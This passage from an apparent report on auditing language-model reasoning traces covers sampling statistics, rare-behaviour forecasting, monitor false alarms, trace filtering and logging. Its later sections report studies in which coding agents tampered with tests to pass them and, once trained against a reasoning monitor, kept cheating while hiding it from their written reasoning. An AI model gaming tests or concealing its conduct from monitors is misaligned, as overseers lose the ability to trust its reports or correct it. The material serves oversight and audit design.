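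In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.4. If they had considered only one behaviour and assumed that the audit would notice it from a single appearance, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.0004 per cent on its rate. They instead assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviours and divided the 5 per cent risk of error equally among them. These precautions raised the limit to 0.003 per cent, a rate at which the sample would contain about 20 cases of a behaviour on average.

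The audit found nothing new. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

### Traces that share a question

Thirty-three traces from one question usually provide less information about a model's average behaviour than 33 traces from different questions. Veterinary researchers have the same problem with cows from the same herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the required sample by the design effect

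$$D = 1+(b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of animals sampled per herd and $\rho$ is the share of the variation that lies between herds. Replacing cows with traces and herds with questions gives the correction for an audit. If $\rho$ is 0, the traces count in full. If it is 1, every trace on a question behaves the same way, and the 33 together count as one observation.

For the model described earlier that misbehaves 60 per cent of the time on one question in 60, $\rho$ is about 0.6 and $D$ is about 20, so 33 traces on one question give about as much information as 1.6 independent traces. An auditor who reads one trace per question needs 299 traces for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. An auditor who reads all 33 traces on each question needs 179 questions, or 5,907 traces, for the same chance.

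Reading one trace from each of many questions is therefore the better way to find out whether a behaviour exists. It can't show how the behaviour is spread across questions, but an auditor can estimate $\rho$ by reading a second trace from some of those questions.

An audit report should also state which unit the auditor counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a figure from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response.

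### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

When a behaviour is too rare for any affordable sample, an auditor can still look at how close the model comes to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way of doing this, mostly at Anthropic. Their starting point is that a query may produce a harmful output once in a thousand samples even if the first hundred are harmless. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, which for misbehaviour is the per-trace rate on that question. The method works as follows:

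1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each query in an evaluation set, by sampling it many times and counting, or more cheaply by computing the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful output.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score higher.
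4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, through those ten points.
5. Extend the line to the share $1/n$ to forecast the highest score among $n$ queries, and convert this back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the upper tail approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the relationship in step 4 approximately linear.

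Suppose one lorry question in 100 has a cheating probability $p$ of at least 0.1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 per cent. If the forecast follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst question by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is 4.6 per cent for the worst question in 10,000 and 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000. At 13 per cent, 33 runs would almost certainly include a cheat, but a majority vote would still almost never return one. Voting starts to make misbehaviour more likely when the probability passes one half. The line reaches that point at about one question in 47 million, which is much too far beyond the evaluation set to trust.

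Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to 900 times larger than the evaluation set. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

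Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is a poor substitute for the many ways a model can misbehave. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75 per cent of the time.

A system that already draws 33 traces per question has done part of step 1, but 33 is too few. If a model cheats on a question 1 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of such batches would contain no cheating. Since the fit uses only the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could stop sampling early on queries that are unlikely to score in the top ten.

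The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set, and that the set is large enough to include the riskiest kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how this can go wrong. Using real prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. If one kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the evaluation set but common enough to appear in deployment, a line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about it. The forecast can also be wrong because the tail curves away from the line.

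Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a small model had to protect a password, fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may improve the score without becoming safer, so they also checked the trained models with measurements not used in training.

### Estimating small probabilities directly

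Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make rare outputs more common and then correct for having done so. They add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more willing to produce harmful text, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful output by how much likelier the altered model was to write it. With $k$ outputs $x_i$, the estimate is

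$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An output that the altered model is 100 times as likely to write counts as a hundredth of a case. This technique, importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no case at all.

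Reading one output per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In one brute-force comparison, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0 per cent. Innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

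The method needs access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors of commercial systems usually lack. Angell and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models. Because the method generates new outputs, it can help estimate $p$ but can't show what was in a trace the system has already discarded.

An estimate of zero needs particular care because some methods search for inputs that trigger a rare event and return exactly zero when the search fails (Parulekar and Liu, 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*). Parulekar and Liu studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models, and found that the best method depended on how errors were penalized. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, and worse when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal.

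### The cost of flagging on any trace

To catch individual cases, a provider could have a monitor read all 33 traces and use the any-flag rule. If the false alarm rate $f$ is 1 per cent and the errors are independent, the rule flags an answer with 33 harmless traces with probability

$$1-(1-f)^{33} = 1-0.99^{33} \approx 28\%$$

Keeping this at 1 per cent requires $f = 1-0.99^{1/33}$, or about 0.03 per cent per trace.

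Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers from 330,000 traces, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of traces that contain misbehaviour and 1 per cent of those that don't. If 1 per cent of traces contained misbehaviour, the monitor would raise about 3,100 correct flags and 3,300 false ones, and 48 per cent of the answers would have at least one flagged trace. If only 1 trace in 10,000 contained misbehaviour, there would be about 31 correct flags and about the same number of false ones as before.

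Requiring two flags per answer reduces the share of harmless answers falsely flagged from 28 to 4 per cent. But it defeats the purpose of reading every trace, because it would flag an answer with just one misbehaving trace only about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent under the any-flag rule.

A better option is to check each flag before acting on it. A second check that clears 97 per cent of the false alarms would cut the false-alarm rate $f$ from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent. When an animal disease is rare or absent, for example, veterinary officials investigate every positive test until they confirm or refute it, so analysts usually treat the whole surveillance programme as free of false alarms (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*).

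The second check on a doubtful trace has to differ from the first. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Doubling the number of ratings to 20 would hardly have helped. Running the same monitor again therefore adds little. A person, or a monitor that works from different evidence, would be more useful. Even a different model may share some of the first one's errors, as the members of Hu and Qu's panel did.

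### Which traces to read

An auditor without the budget to read every trace has to choose which ones to read. Suppose the same system produces 10,000 answers from 33 traces each, and the auditor can read only 10,000 traces. Assume that 1 per cent of traces contain misbehaviour, that 20 per cent of the traces without misbehaviour reach a different answer from the one returned, and that the monitor makes no mistakes.

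If misbehaviour changes the answer and loses the vote, all the misbehaving traces are in the minority. They make up a share of the minority traces equal to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times0.2} \approx 4.8\%$$

so 10,000 reads of minority traces find about 480. Random reading finds about 100, and reading one winning trace per answer finds almost none.

If the misbehaving traces reach the winning answer instead, as in the run that copied last week's lorry total, the minority traces are all honest, and an auditor who reads only those will miss the misbehaviour. Misbehaving traces then make up $0.01/(0.01+0.99\times0.8)$ of the winning ones, or about 1.2 per cent.

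The last column of the table is for the model that misbehaves 60 per cent of the time on one question in 60. Its misbehaving traces give the same wrong answer, which usually becomes the final answer.

| How the auditor spends 10,000 reads | Misbehaviour changes the answer and loses | Misbehaviour reaches the usual winning answer | Misbehaviour on a few questions, where it usually wins |
|---|---|---|---|
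| One winning trace per answer | about 0 | 125 | about 160 |
| Random traces | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Minority traces | 480 | about 0 | about 15 |
| Half random, half minority | 290 | 50 | about 60 |
| Half winning, half minority | 240 | 62 | about 90 |

An auditor normally doesn't know which column applies. Reading only minority traces does best in one column and very badly in the other two. Both mixed rules find a useful number of cases in all three, though fewer than the best rule for each. Random reading never fails completely, and it also works where there is no majority, as with drafts of a contract.

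A mixed sample can still give an unbiased estimate of $p$. If half the reads are random and half are minority traces, the auditor can calculate the rate from the random half. If half are winning traces and half are minority traces, the auditor weights each group's rate by its share of all traces. In the first column, minority traces are 20.8 per cent of the total and 4.8 per cent of them misbehave, while none of the winning traces do, so multiplying the two percentages gives the correct rate of 1 per cent. For very rare failures, Williams and colleagues similarly propose sampling heavily where misalignment is likely and then correcting for the bias.

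Targeted reading helps most when the auditor knows which traces are riskier. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a disease of deer, gives an example in which animals that died from causes other than hunting or slaughter are five times as likely to be infected as the rest. To have a 40 per cent chance of detecting the disease in an area, inspectors need 17 samples if 80 per cent come from the high-risk group, and 50 if only 10 per cent do. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding ratio for minority traces. A first audit should include enough minority and majority traces to estimate it, so that auditors can later read more of whichever kind is riskier.

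### Going back to questions where the samples disagree

An auditor can also use the amount of disagreement on a question to decide where to read more traces. In the earlier example, the model misbehaves on one question in 60. On an ordinary question, an average of 6.6 of the 33 traces disagree with the winning answer, and the chance that 12 or more disagree is only 2 per cent. On a question where the model misbehaves 60 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 72 per cent, because the honest traces form a large minority.

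An auditor who went back to every question with at least 12 dissenting traces would revisit about 330 of the 10,000. The model would often misbehave on about 120 of these, or 36 per cent. Reading five randomly chosen traces on each of the 330 questions, about 1,700 in all, would expose nearly all of the 120.

Real audits would do worse, because honest traces disagree more on harder questions. Many of the questions with 12 dissenting traces would be hard ones, so the auditor would need to compare questions of similar difficulty. The method also doesn't help find misbehaviour that occurs at a rate of 1 per cent on every question, because this usually adds at most one dissenting vote. If cheating reaches the same answer as honest work, the method could steer the auditor away from the affected questions, since copying increases agreement.

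Confirmed misbehavior in one trace is a stronger reason to go back and read more, because this model's other traces on the same question are far more likely to contain misbehavior than traces chosen at random.

### What to do with a flagged trace

The obvious response to a flagged trace is to drop it before the system votes or selects, which can make the system much less likely to return misbehaviour. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of misbehaving traces and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. On the question where 60 per cent of traces misbehave, filtering leaves about 14 of the 33 traces, of which one misbehaves on average, so the vote almost never returns misbehaviour, whereas without the filter it usually would. If 1 per cent of traces misbehave and the system uses best-of-33 with a scorer that ranks misbehaving traces above honest ones, the filter lowers the risk of selecting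 a misbehaving trace from 28 to 1.6 per cent.

These figures are based on the assumption that the monitor's misses are random. If it fails to recognise a particular trick, it will probably miss it in every trace that uses it, and the vote will return the same bad answer as before.

Filtering can also remove evidence of misbehaviour. In the example, it discards 19 of the 20 misbehaving traces, so an auditor who received only the 14 remaining traces would see a misbehaviour rate of 7 per cent on that question instead of 60. The remaining misbehaviour is the kind this monitor misses, so running the same monitor on those traces would make the system look even better. A provider can avoid this by excluding flagged traces from the vote but keeping them, with their flags, for review. It could also record what the vote would have been without the filter. If removing flagged traces changes the answer,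 misbehaviour was probably about to decide the result, and a person should look at the case.

Baker and colleagues tested filtering in coding tasks where a program could check whether the agent had tampered with the tests. A GPT-4o monitor read only the reasoning and rejected attempts until one passed or it had rejected 32. For an agent with ordinary training, the cheating rate among accepted attempts stayed low. Midway through training, however, the agent cheated so often and openly that in many cases the monitor rejected all 32. A provider that filters traces therefore has to decide what to do when the monitor rejects every trace. Returning no answer is safer than lowering the threshold until something passes.

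Baker and colleagues also used the same monitor as a training signal, rewarding another agent only when it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. At first, this agent produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary agent and cheated no more often. Later it still cheated at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, and the monitor caught almost none of its cheating. It would describe a plausible plan for fixing the code, then edit a test to make it pass. Filtering no longer helped, because the agent had learned to write reasoning that the monitor didn't flag.

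Dropping a trace from one vote doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can't learn from it to hide anything, however often the provider does it. But a developer who later fine-tunes the model on answers that passed the filter makes the filter part of training, which is easy to do by accident. *PosteriorBench* (2026) suggests such training could be effective. In its comparison of ways to get a model to produce a rare behaviour on demand, no earlier training method did better than the simple baseline of fine-tuning on collected samples of the behaviour. Fine-tuning on traces that a monitor had cleared would probably teach a model to write traces that the monitor clears, whether or not its conduct improved.

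Weaker forms of pressure are harder to rule out. During a real training run, OpenAI used flagged traces to find and repair faulty tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes only the cheating the monitor detects, which could gradually favour cheating it misses. They had found no evidence of this effect, and leaving known faults in place would keep rewarding the model for exploiting them. A developer can at least keep a second monitor out of training, filtering and repairs, and use it only to measure whether the first is catching less than it used to.

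### What the system has to log

None of these calculations works without a record of how many traces the system started. An auditor who receives three misbehaving traces can't estimate a rate without knowing whether they came from 300 runs or 300,000. For each question, a useful log would contain:

- the number of runs started, with an identifier that links them to the returned answer;
- the text of each trace, with its actions and the results of its tool calls;
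- each trace's answer and score, and whether it counted towards the result;
- the monitor's verdict on each trace, recorded before the monitor learned which answer had won;
- for synthesis, the exact prompt that the synthesising model received after any shortening, and the trace it wrote.

The log should also include pruned branches, with the rule that stopped each one and its last score or probed answer. In Bi and colleagues' standard test, a log of only completed traces would omit seven eighths of the runs. The auditor should count these unfinished fragments separately. If a model usually starts to cheat only after long, unsuccessful work on a problem, the fragments might contain no sign of it, and counting them as full traces would make the $3/n$ limit much too low.

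At 10,000 tokens per trace and about four bytes per token, the 33 traces for one answer take up 1.3 megabytes, and those for the 10,000 answers in the example take up 13 gigabytes. A service that produced a billion such answers a day would generate 1.3 petabytes of text daily before compression. The provider could store everything for a few weeks, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, and then keep only the flagged traces, a random sample and the counts. If all 10,000 traces in a random sample are clean, that puts an upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the average rate, however many traces the sample came from.

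Privacy is probably the harder constraint. Each of the 33 traces may repeat what the user wrote and add guesses about the user that never appear in the answer. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, developer traffic and conversations with attached files, so their rates cover only part of what the models do. A model has more opportunity to cause harm in some of the excluded uses, such as coding through a developer interface.

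If a provider has promised not to keep a customer's data, a monitor could still read the traces before they are deleted and store only the number of runs and the number of flags. The provider would then know how often runs were flagged but couldn't check whether the flags were correct, so it would have to estimate the false alarm rate from other traffic.

Outside auditors rarely have logs to work from. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by regenerating the last response in 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users had agreed to its release. Their estimates of how often the model misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders its models' reasoning, and withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to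 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. With this method, an outsider can roughly estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat, but can't tell what was in the traces behind a particular answer.

*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, recommends that developers design systems to preserve the means of oversight, because the signals auditors rely on now are likely to erode. With parallel sampling, developers have to decide before the system runs which traces to keep, because sampling again produces new traces and can't recover the deleted ones.
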